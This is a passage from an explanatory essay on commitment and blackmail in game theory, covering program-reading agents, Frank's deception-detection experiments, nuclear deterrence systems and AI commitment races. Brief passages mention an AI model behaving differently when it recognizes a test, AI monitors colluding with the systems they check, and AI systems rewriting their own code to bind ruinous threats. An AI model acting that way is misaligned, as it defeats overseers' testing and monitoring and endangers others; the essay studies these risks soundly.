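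When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its text is equally consistent with both players sharing and both taking. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to reach cooperation in this situation, and Oesterheld's program needs its random chance of cooperating. The language model chose sharing without any such mechanism. As Glass says, it replaces proof with judgement, so it still works when a strategy is paraphrased, but it sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy. His design also prevents a player from writing one strategy and following another, because the model that reads each document also carries it out.

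### Reading a network's weights

In all these experiments the models read programs or prose. The models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. If the baron were a network, he could give the countess his weights, but she could not read them the way she could read a short program.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why one network can't easily take another's weights as input. First, a network large enough to read its opponent would be larger than the opponent, which would then have to grow to read it. Second, very different lists of weights can describe the same behaviour. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change what it computes, so a single layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Avoiding CliqueBot's problem would require finding what all these lists have in common,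 and Lin and colleagues think there is currently no workable way to do that.

They propose that agents should act through written programs instead. In their experiments, o4-mini read an opponent's program, wrote a reply, and revised it using the results. It quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but its performance was unstable in a harder one about gathering food. The players in all four games had shared interests, so none had a reason to show a false program.

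When agents act through programs, other players can read each move, but the underlying strategy may stay hidden. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, the program a model had just studied was already out of date because its opponent was about to write another. To predict the next program, a player would have to understand the model that writes it. The argument over original and edited code applies here too, with the model's weights as the original.

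Weights do let the countess run a copy of the model without understanding how it decides. Cooper and colleagues note that simulation-based programs have the same advantage over proof-based ones. But a language model's answer may depend on the exact wording of her refusal, and she can't try every wording. If the copy behaves differently when it recognizes a test, her results may not match what the model does when she really refuses. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that separately trained networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

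Agents may also know something about each other without the code or weights, for example by questioning a model or knowing its model family. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* represents this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs with better information could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation also evolved in simulations. The paper treats this partly as a danger, because AI systems assigned to check one another's work might use the same information to collude.

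## How people and states signal what they would do

People can't exchange source code, but they can often tell something about one another. A countess who has known a baron for years may have noticed whether he keeps his word, and she can watch his face while he makes a demand.

### Translucent people

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on people's partial knowledge of how others are disposed to act in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), before he proposed his test for carrying out plans. He called people transparent if others can always tell how they are disposed to act, and opaque if others can never tell. He thought real people are translucent, which means others can do better than guess but are sometimes wrong.

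Gauthier compared two dispositions in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A defector, which he called a "straightforward maximizer", always defects. A conditional cooperator, which he called a "constrained maximizer", cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Each player gets *u*₂ if both cooperate and *u*₁ if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 1.

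Suppose that a fraction *r* of the population are conditional cooperators. When two of them meet, there is a probability *p* that they recognize each other and cooperate; if they don't, both defect. When one of them meets a defector, there is a probability *q* that she mistakes him for a cooperator and he exploits her. On average, a conditional cooperator gets

*r*[*pu*₂ + (1 − *p*)*u*₁] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*u*₁ = *u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁,

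and a defector gets

*r*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*u*₁] + (1 − *r*)*u*₁ = *u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).

Both start from *u*₁, the payoff from mutual defection. The conditional cooperator gains when she finds another cooperator and loses when a defector fools her, while the defector gains whenever he fools somebody. Cooperators therefore do better if

*rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) > *rq*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

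*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)].

The first term on the right measures how tempting it is to exploit a cooperator. The second measures the danger from defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. If *u*₂ is 2/3, *u*₁ is 1/3 and half the population are cooperators, the terms come to 2 and 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. Cooperators who recognize each other 90% of the time would then come out ahead only if defectors fooled them less than 30% of the time. The ratio would have to exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population were cooperators, and 2 even if nearly everybody were.

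According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility. Gauthier meant that a person should actually acquire this disposition. But someone who only looked like a conditional cooperator would do even better, because others would trust her and she could exploit that trust. The argument therefore works only to the extent that people's appearance reflects what they would do. Critics complained that Gauthier never explained how anyone adopts a disposition that will constrain her later choices.

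### Emotions that are hard to fake

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that emotions commit people to acts that would otherwise not be in their interest. In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. To get it back, Jones would have to spend a day in court, which would cost him $300 in lost earnings. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith can tell that Jones would be furious enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone.

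Jones has a temper, but he may never have thought of it as a strategy, and he hasn't done anything to commit himself. When his temper deters others, he has no occasion to lose it. Guilt makes promises credible in the same way that anger makes threats credible, because a person who would feel terrible about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out.

A temper deters people only if they can see it. Frank argues that emotions produce expressions and tones of voice that are difficult to control deliberately, so a calm person can't easily imitate an angry one. Schelling, whose work inspired Frank, had looked for external devices that bind people, such as bets and contracts. Frank thought that evolution had also supplied internal ones, such as anger.

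Biologists call a trait of this kind a "green beard", after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. The danger is that some individuals will have the beard without the tendency to help. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that even if the signal is harder for defectors to send, any mutation that let them send it as easily as cooperators would eventually spread. They think an arms race between deceivers and increasingly suspicious observers is more plausible, and it could leave a population in which people mostly cooperate and occasionally get cheated. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* adds that one side could win such a race, since it may have more to gain from winning.

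*Can we see inside?* (Vogt, Efferson and Fehr, 2013) describes a prediction of evolutionary theory that visible traits should become reliable signs of behaviour in coordination games, where both players do best by matching each other, but not in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody in a coordination game gains by being misread. Blackmail is more like a social dilemma, because a harmless baron gains if the countess thinks he is vindictive.

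### How well people read each other

Frank tested his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. They put 99 students who had never met into groups of three and gave each group 30 minutes to talk. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group. They could make promises, but nothing enforced them. Each student then chose privately and predicted what the other two would do, which gave 198 predictions.

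The players cooperated 73.7% of the time, and the students predicted cooperation 81.3% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right in 80.7% of cases and their predictions of defection in 56.8%, so about 76% of all predictions were correct. Random guessing in the same proportions would have been right about 65% of the time, so the students had learned something in half an hour. But always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time.

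The payoffs in this experiment were $3, $2, $1 and $0, three times Gauthier's 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so his condition gives a rough test of whether the students read each other well enough. The percentages imply that they expected cooperation from about 89% of the people who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. Two cooperators recognize each other only if both predict correctly, so *p* is at most 0.89. If *q* is 0.6, then *p*/*q* is at most about 1.5. With 73.7% of players cooperating, it would need to exceed 2.36, so people who cooperated whenever they trusted their partner would have earned less than people who always defected.

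That fits the evidence in *Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher 2005). Subjects there also predicted each other's choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players, whatever the others could detect. This is a serious objection by Frank's own standard. His reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (Frank 2005), restates his rule that economists may credit people with unselfish tastes only if they can plausibly show that such tastes don't hold people back in competition.

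Predictions in later experiments were often less accurate than those in Frank's. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three new studies and combined the results with those of the original study and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who later cooperates, divided by the odds of predicting it from someone who later defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than guessing.

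| Study | People | Predictions | Minutes of talk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002), reanalysed | 143 | 394 | 10 | 2.58 |
| First new study | 60 | 168 | 25 | 0.90 |
| Second new study | 84 | 167 | 30 | 2.19 |
| Third new study | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 | 4.00 |
| All six combined | | | | 2.19 |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined figure runs from 1.34 to 3.57, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the studies' results vary more than sampling error would explain, and the first new study, which also had the largest groups (up to four people), found no ability at all. The combined effect is also small. If players expect cooperation from 80% of cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that they also expect it from about 65% of defectors.

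Sparks and colleagues left out players who had announced that they would defect. In every known case, these players' partners believed the announcement and were right. A player has good reason to pretend that he will cooperate but hardly any to pretend that he will defect, so only an announcement of defection is strong evidence by itself.

Manson and colleagues made one important change by keeping the game secret until the conversation was over. They had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three same-sex strangers. Each student then chose, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or give it away, and the experimenters doubled any money given away. The students gave it away in 136 of 206 decisions (66%). After playing, they predicted each other's choices for $1 per correct guess and did no better than chance.

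Other people watched videos of the conversations. Those who knew they would have to predict choices in a game did no better than chance either. Those who didn't know came close to beating chance, but were reliable only about people of the opposite sex. An earlier experiment had linked selfish choices with crossing one's arms, leaning back, and touching one's hands or face. Manson and colleagues counted these gestures and found that they did not predict choices in the game.

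In the first design, students know that a game is coming, so they can decide during the conversation what they will do, and may lie about it. Their partners may therefore succeed by detecting a present intention or a lie. When nobody knows about the game, partners can detect only a more general disposition. Frank's theory is about dispositions, so the failure in the second design counts against it, although ten minutes of small talk gives students little time to show their character.

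Conversation may also change what people do. In one laboratory experiment, talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The experimenters attributed roughly 74% of the increase to players recognizing who was cooperative and acting accordingly, and the other 26% to promises that people didn't want to break. On those figures, talking mostly reveals who is already cooperative, but it also creates some new commitments.

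In all these experiments, the player whose behaviour was being predicted went on to choose, so the experimenters could check the prediction. Nobody can check the countess's prediction of what the baron would have done if she hadn't paid. Skill at predicting what a student will do in five minutes is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting how a man would behave after a refusal he doesn't expect.

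Even if the skill carried over, it would do the baron little good. Suppose that the countess believes a committed baron with probability *a* and a harmless one with probability *b*, and pays whenever she believes. A committed baron gets 10*a* − 100(1 − *a*) on average, while a harmless one gets 10*b*, so being committed pays only if

*a* > (100 + 10*b*)/110.

Even if she never believed a harmless baron, a committed one would gain on average only if she believed him more than 91% of the time. If she were only as perceptive as Frank's students, believing 89% of committed barons and 60% of harmless ones, a committed baron would lose about 2 on average and a harmless one would make about 6, so a baron would do better to practise seeming committed than to commit.

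### Sealed letters and a secret machine

No state has ever retaliated for a nuclear attack on itself, so governments have no record of how another government would respond to one. Everyone involved can also see beforehand that retaliation would be hard to justify when the time came. If an enemy had already destroyed most of a country, destroying the enemy's cities in return would kill millions of people who had no part in the decision, and might protect nobody.

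Britain deals with the problem with "letters of last resort". A new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The navy keeps each letter in a safe on board. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and putting the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

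Britain's prime minister has written down what he or she wants the submarines to do, and the letter is kept in a safe, where an enemy can't read it. Writing it is a real step, like making a private resolution, but the commander and crew would still have to carry out the order.

Because the letters are secret, the prime minister can't influence the enemy by writing "retaliate", just as the house buyer can't influence the seller with a bet the seller can't see. Her order matters only if deterrence has already failed. An enemy who thought this through might expect her to write "do not retaliate", unless she wants revenge or thinks she has a duty to carry out the threat. But if the letters were public, a prime minister who couldn't bring herself to order retaliation would have to reveal that to the world. Secrecy lets her benefit from the enemy's suspicion that another prime minister would have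 ordered it, and perhaps that she has.

Some politicians have said afterwards what they would have done. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told the historian Peter Hennessy that he would have given the order if necessary, but could never have forgiven himself had he survived. Denis Healey, defence secretary in the 1960s and one of the people who might have had to decide in the prime minister's place, said long afterwards that he would not have retaliated.

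Serving politicians have more reason to be careful. In 2016 a member of parliament asked Theresa May, then prime minister, whether she would authorize a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She said yes, and explained that deterrence only works if enemies know this. That also gave her a reason to say yes whatever was in the letters. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, was easier to believe when he said in 2015 that he would never use the weapons, for the same reason that the students believed people who announced they would defect.

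The Soviet Union's system, Perimeter, worked differently. It went into service in 1985, and the journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis, the leadership could activate the system. A small crew deep underground was to launch special rockets if the system was active, the crew had lost contact with the leadership, and sensors were detecting nuclear explosions. The rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the final step.

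| | Letters of last resort | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders settle in advance | an instruction, which may be not to retaliate | a procedure for retaliating after their deaths |
| Who still has to act | the submarine's commander and crew | the crew in the bunker |
| What the enemy knew during the Cold War | that Britain had submarines and might retaliate | officially, nothing |

Perimeter is closer to a doomsday machine than the letters are. A doomsday machine retaliates whatever anyone wants at the time, so it would be the state's equivalent of the baron's locked letters. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and Western readers learned of it mainly from the American analyst Bruce Blair's work in 1993. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the title character complains that a doomsday machine is useless if it is kept secret.

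That is true of Perimeter as a threat, but Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it, said that it was also meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader with only a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles may feel that he must launch now or never, and the warning may be false. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died could wait to see whether the warning was real. The commitment could therefore do some good even if no enemy knew about it, because it gave the leader himself a reason to wait.

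### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Gregory Kavka wrote about the morality of deterrent threats in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), five years before his toxin puzzle. He described a leader who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, but if it failed, the leader would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. The leader probably needs the actual intention, so he can't rely on bluffing.

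Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do something you know to be wrong. Kavka argued that this principle fails for some intentions meant to deter. We normally condemn an intention because it leads to the act, but a deterrent intention also has effects of its own, mainly preventing the situation in which the agent would act. He thought that if such an intention would probably save millions of lives, it can be right to form it even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

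His second paradox is that a rational and morally good leader can't form the intention to retaliate. The leader knows he would have conclusive reasons against retaliating, and, as in the toxin puzzle, wanting the benefits of an intention isn't enough to form it.

The third paradox follows from the other two. If the intention is right to have, and a good person can't have it, then it may be right for a good person to corrupt himself. He might cultivate a hatred of the enemy, or persuade himself that revenge is just, until he really would retaliate. Like the mild baron, Kavka's leader would have to change his disposition to become dangerous, and not just reveal it, because as he is he would hold back.

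David Lewis replied in "Devil's Bargains and the Real World" (1984) and granted that Kavka's case is possible. In his view, a man who makes himself ready to massacre innocent people to prevent war has done something good, and is now ready to do something monstrous. Lewis called him a strange mixture of good and evil, and saw no need to combine the two into a single verdict.

He denied, however, that real nuclear powers face this bargain. He relied on "existential deterrence", a term from McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. A country with weapons that can survive an attack deters its enemies just by having them. Whatever its leaders intend or announce, no sensible enemy would risk his own cities by assuming they won't retaliate. Decent leaders therefore don't need to corrupt themselves, because they can keep the weapons without intending to use them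 against cities.

The arithmetic supports Lewis when the enemy has much more to lose than to gain. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 by attacking and lose 200 if the other side retaliated. He should hold back if he thinks the chance of retaliation is more than 1 in 200, far below the 1 in 10 that the countess needed. Few governments could convince an enemy that the chance was lower than that, even if they tried.

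But the enemy's doubt needs some basis. If he knew that every leader and officer on the other side was as scrupulous as Kavka's, their missiles wouldn't frighten him. Existential deterrence works for decent leaders partly because the enemy can't rule out that they are vindictive, or that a submarine commander is. It is also less convincing when a country promises to defend its allies. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris, and gave this as a reason for France to have its own nuclear weapons.

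Kavka's argument assumes that the enemy can see through a bluff, while Lewis's assumes that the enemy can't clearly see that a leader would hold back. These assumptions can't both hold to the same degree. If governments read each other no better than the students did, Lewis's is the safer one. A president who has never decided what he would do after an attack has no intention for a spy to discover, and Lewis's account doesn't require him to have one.

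## Whether it matters who commits first

The baron and the countess seem to face more pressure to decide in advance than a president who relies on existential deterrence. If whoever precommits first wins, as a commenter claimed in 2010, the baron should hurry to commit to exposure and the countess to refusal. FAWS's critic replied that there is no "first", because each already has a strategy and a strategy has no date.

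The critic then raised counterfactual mugging. If Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, hadn't the coin "precommitted" before FAWS did? FAWS answered in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* that only the time when he learned about the mugging mattered. He took the slogan to mean that a party wins if it can make the other learn of its precommitment before the other has made one. Committing early doesn't help by itself, but a countess who learns that the baron is already committed has a reason to make an exception for him.

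The critic had once agreed, but had come to think that a good general strategy already covers how to respond to news of other people's commitments. FAWS agreed that the timing of such a general commitment doesn't matter, but timing does matter for specific commitments, such as a vow not to respond to this baron's blackmail, because nobody can make those before anticipating the situation.

Suppose the baron signs a binding contract on Monday to expose the countess if she refuses, and posts her a copy. On Tuesday, before the copy arrives, she binds herself never to pay. He was first by the calendar, but it does him no good. The result depends on what each of them knew when settling the matter (his payoff is first):

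| Who learned of the other's commitment in time | Result |
|---|---|
| The countess | she pays: 10, −10 |
| The baron | he keeps quiet: 0, 0 |
| Neither | she refuses and he exposes her: −100, −100 |

The person who commits later can also win. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man on a desert island who has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He enslaves his only companion by threatening to blow up the island. The companion then visibly turns himself into someone who ignores threats. The master changed first, but each threat is a separate decision, and he knows that another one would fail. He could have prevented this by threatening in advance to ignore any such change, but he didn't think of it. In Parfit's ending, the master briefly forgets that his companion has changed and threatens him over a coconut, the companion refuses, and both die.

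### Superior epistemic vantage

In Armstrong's model, the baron has power over the countess because his tactic can depend on what she does, while she treats his tactic as fixed. This explanation doesn't mention timing. Armstrong said the baron has a "superior epistemic vantage", a term he took from Yudkowsky.

Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other. Each would have to be right that the other treats its choice as fixed and adjusts its own choice in response. But the countess's brother, an archduke, could have the advantage over the baron. He could threaten to shoot the baron if he chooses the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic, and leave him alone otherwise. The baron would treat that threat as fixed and choose a harmless tactic.

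One reader thought that the archduke needed no special position, because he could make exposure unacceptable to the baron and ensure that the countess knew it. That would work against an ordinary baron, but Armstrong's baron can commit himself to any threat, however much carrying it out would hurt him. The prospect of being shot would deter him no more than the prospect of burning down his palace, since he expects the countess to pay before he has to carry out the threat.

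Armstrong's original post also claimed that a countess in the inferior position could not raise herself out of it. Yudkowsky objected that he had meant only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed, and that a baron who happens to have the superior vantage wins. He said she could instead refuse to pay, whatever the baron does, and if the baron's program then went into an endless loop, that would be the baron's problem. Yudkowsky thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats".

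Armstrong replied that a countess who could stop treating the baron's tactic as fixed was never really treating it as fixed. This is true of her program as written, but it doesn't explain why anyone would write that program. Another commenter suggested that her trouble was a defective decision procedure, and that "epistemic" was the wrong word. That seems right, because both programs in Armstrong's model predict each other correctly, so the baron doesn't know more than she does. He wins because she always makes the best reply to what she knows about him. Armstrong answered that nobody yet had a procedure that reliably responded to offers but not to threats, so every procedure anyone could then design would count as defective.

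### Programs that depend on each other

A later discussion on LessWrong considers what happens when both sides try to make the other's choice depend on their own. In its example, a new mayor with dark secrets has herself hypnotized on a live broadcast so that she can never give in to blackmail. The hypnosis is unbreakable, so rational blackmailers give up. Other mayors copy her, until one receives a video on election night. It shows the local crime boss being hypnotized to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor has been hypnotized to resist.

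If the mayor gives in, the boss gains 20 and the mayor loses 10. If the mayor refuses, the boss carries out the threat, which costs him 1 and the mayor 100. One participant replaced the two people with short programs, which behave roughly as follows:

| The boss's program | The mayor's program | Result (boss, mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| blackmail only if the mayor would then pay | refuse anyone who runs that program | no blackmail: 0, 0 |
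| always blackmail | refuse a boss who runs the conditional program, pay any other | the mayor pays: 20, −10 |
| always blackmail | always refuse | the boss carries out the threat: −1, −100 |
| run the mayor's program and blackmail if it would pay | run the boss's program and refuse if that would prevent blackmail | neither program ever halts |

A fixed rule does well against a program that adjusts to it, and two opposed fixed rules produce the worst result. The participant argued that logic alone can't give the mayor an advantage. The programs only output ones and zeros, and which digit stands for blackmail is arbitrary. Any purely logical proof that a mayor can always protect herself would therefore also prove that a boss can always succeed.

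But the payoffs are asymmetric. A boss who blackmails every mayor comes out ahead if more than one in 21 pays, because a failed threat costs him so little. A mayor who expects him to carry out the threat would save 90 by paying. So if both are tempted to adopt a fixed rule, the boss risks much less by doing so.

In the last row, each program waits for the other to finish. Real agents would have to stop calculating at some point and choose. An agent that stops early can fix its rule and leave the other to adjust, which gives it a reason not to think for too long.

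### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes what follows from this reason for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Unless reputation matters enough to restrain them, such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to anyone whose threat they believe.

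His first example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose each driver's payoff is −100 for a crash, −20 for swerving, and 10 for going straight while the other swerves. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before noticing what the other has done, they crash.

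Kokotajlo, like FAWS, says that "first" doesn't refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the others in its own order, and gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far. It may learn about a commitment just by thinking, since working out what a clever opponent would do can reveal the opponent's commitment as surely as watching the opponent make it. An agent may therefore want to commit before it thinks very hard about anyone else. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

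Agents can end up in conflict even if they only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullies, then meet many years later and discover that they disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution would give them, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

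Suppose the systems, A and B, must divide 100 plots of land, and will get nothing if they fight. Each values a plot at 1, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 plots, because that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 66.7 plots and B about 33.3. If A thinks the second division is fair and has bound itself to punish anyone who offers it less than 66.7, while B thinks the first is fair and has bound itself to punish anyone who demands more than 50 from it, they will fight.

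Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early applies while they still know little and may not yet be intelligent in the relevant ways. He also doubts that the rarity of ruinous fights among people is reassuring, because a machine could bind itself simply by changing its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone very badly if she had been able to make any commitment credible. He wasn't certain that the problem was big, but thought the stakes justified more work on it.

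Another commenter pointed out that if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the steering wheel. Similarly, a mayor could resolve never to open a video from a crime boss. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is a bit like making a commitment, because the driver binds himself to act on what he already believes. If each driver wrongly assumes the other can still see, they may crash anyway.

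### Whether updateless agents would race

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best by its earlier beliefs, so it might seem not to need to hurry to commit. One reader argued, much as the critic had in 2010, that such agents can't race to commit at all, because when they calculate a decision they only discover what it was always going to be.

Martín Soto, who had worked on the question with Demski, agreed that there may already be a timeless mathematical fact about what each agent will choose, but argued that there can still be an order between these facts. Neither agent knows them yet, and the agents may reach them by different routes. While they are still working them out, one can stop after less thought and leave the other to respond.

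Soto argued in 2024 that updateless choice doesn't remove the danger, because an agent still has to decide which of its actions will depend on what it learns. A driver whose policy is to swerve only if the other driver goes straight will never crash, but anyone who knows her policy can go straight and make her swerve. If her policy is to always go straight, nobody can exploit her, but she may die. Which policy is better depends on what she believed about other drivers when she made the choice.

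If the chance that the other driver goes straight is *q*, and nothing she does will change it, going straight is worth

10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*,

and swerving is worth −20. She should therefore go straight if *q* is below 3/11, or about 27%. Suppose each of two updateless drivers starts out thinking that *q* is 20%. Each expects to lose 12 on average by going straight and 20 by swerving, so both adopt the policy of going straight whatever they learn later. They both lose 100, even though each chose the best policy by her own earlier beliefs.

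Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the problem remains, because the earlier self still has to decide how the later one will respond, and may do so based on poor beliefs.

Another reader suggested a compromise in which agents choose a policy using everything they work out by calculation but nothing they observe. Thinking clearly would then never hurt them, and races to commit would end reasonably. The reader accepted that such an agent would do badly in some cases, such as a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. Soto doubted that all agents would make the same compromise, since some might expect to gain by refusing.

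He also doubted that greater intelligence would be enough. As a player gets better at Go, beating a human becomes easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. More intelligent agents might find better ways to cheat as well as to cooperate.

Yudkowsky had suggested earlier, in reply to Kokotajlo, how an agent might resist a committed bully without always fighting. Two players have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. If someone demands $6 when you think $5 is fair, agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than

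$6 × 5/6 = $5

to the person who makes it, so there is no profit in committing to it, however early. A sterner rule would be to refuse every time, but that turns any small disagreement about fairness into a certain loss for both sides. In the dispute over land, B could accept A's demand for 66.7 plots just under 75% of the time. A would expect to get slightly less than 50 plots, and the chance of war would fall from certainty to a little over 25%.

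Soto answered that a bully can use the same kind of rule in reverse, punishing you in proportion to how far your idea of fairness is from his. Each player is then trying to change what the other will accept, and Yudkowsky's rule works only if the bully adjusts. The rule can't deter someone who committed without considering it. Yudkowsky later said that he had described properties a solution should have, and that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem. Wei Dai was unsure whether a good solution exists even in theory.

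DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), takes a position between these. He expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. He thinks these arguments lead people to underestimate the value of technical work on preventing conflict between AI systems.

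### Proposed remedies

One proposal, the Boomerang protocol, gives agents time to take back a hasty commitment. Agents make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrives. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, the agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, in a scrambled form that others can check later but can't yet read. Anyone else who learns the decision too early can cancel the commitment. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's commitment only if that commitment becomes final before its own does.

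Suppose that in Chicken with a one-minute delay, one second after the start, Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same. Under ordinary rules they would crash. In this version, Bob can submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine." She keeps hers, so he swerves and loses 20 instead of 100. An extra rule could let Alice's decision depend on a later commitment of Bob's. Bob could then offer that, if she stops, he will stop too, publicly admit that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose only 1.

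The protocol gives the agents a shared record of who was first, so clock time matters again. The agents still race, but only at the start, and losing does less harm. The protocol also makes two demanding assumptions, that everyone can see every commitment and that nobody can bind themselves in any other way. Alice could announce her decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it without revealing the secret needed to unscramble it, which would make her commitment credible at once. Bob could also go straight despite being second, perhaps to gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

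*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) recommends the opposite, that agents commit before they look at anyone else's commitment. The post argues that an agent needn't rush, because it can think for as long as it likes provided it hasn't yet simulated the other side. Nobody can intimidate it during that time, and once it has committed, threats come too late. Its commitment should be moderate, since the other side is also committing without looking.

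The post tests this on a pie. Each side commits to taking 51% and to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%. For every percentage point by which a side falls short of its 51%, it also destroys half a point of the other's share. More generally, if both sides demand *d*% and the punishments leave each with *x*%, then

*x* = (100 − *d*) − ½(*d* − *x*), so *x* = 200 − 3*d*.

If both sides demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so they lose six points between them over an overlap of two. The same rule is much harsher on larger mistakes. If both demand 60%, each keeps 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, neither gets anything. The punishments discourage excessive demands. Without the second one, a side could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone timid, and still keep 49% if the other side demanded 51%.

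The remedy assumes that agents can avoid observing each other until they are ready. Within days of publishing the post, its author began to doubt this, because an agent might happen to imagine its opponent accurately while deciding what to demand. The author then found a worse problem. An agent might make an exception for opponents who had bound themselves to an ultimatum before they could have known about the exception. Giving in to them would avoid a pointless fight and seemingly couldn't encourage anyone to commit, because these opponents had already done so. But if agents reason like this, binding yourself to an ultimatum benefits you after all, as long as you do it without knowing that it will.

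FAWS's countess made almost the same exception in 2010, when she agreed to pay only the barons who would have threatened her regardless of her policy. A commenter on the 2025 post replied that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, even if the issuer can no longer change anything. That works only if the earlier decision-maker could foresee the refusal, but the exception is for those who couldn't. The post's author then claimed only that the method would keep small overlaps from escalating.

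A third approach accepts that agents may make incompatible commitments and tries to make the clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced "safe Pareto improvements" in 2021 for people who leave their bargaining to representatives. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the representatives would have bargained. For instance, two governments might agree that whenever their negotiators would have started a war, they will instead accept an outcome that both prefer to war. They don't have to agree on what is fair or on who committed first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.

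Making conflict less harmful also makes stubbornness more attractive. If the two drivers arrange for a crash to do each of them 30 units of harm instead of 100, going straight becomes worthwhile whenever the chance that the other driver does the same is below 75%, instead of 27%. They might then crash so much more often that they would have been better off without the arrangement. It is safe only if each side keeps bargaining as though a crash would still be ruinous. Neither side has to see the other's commitments before making its own, but each has to be able to tell that the other has adopted the arrangement and isn't demanding more because of it. For that, each would need to know what the other would have demanded without the arrangement.
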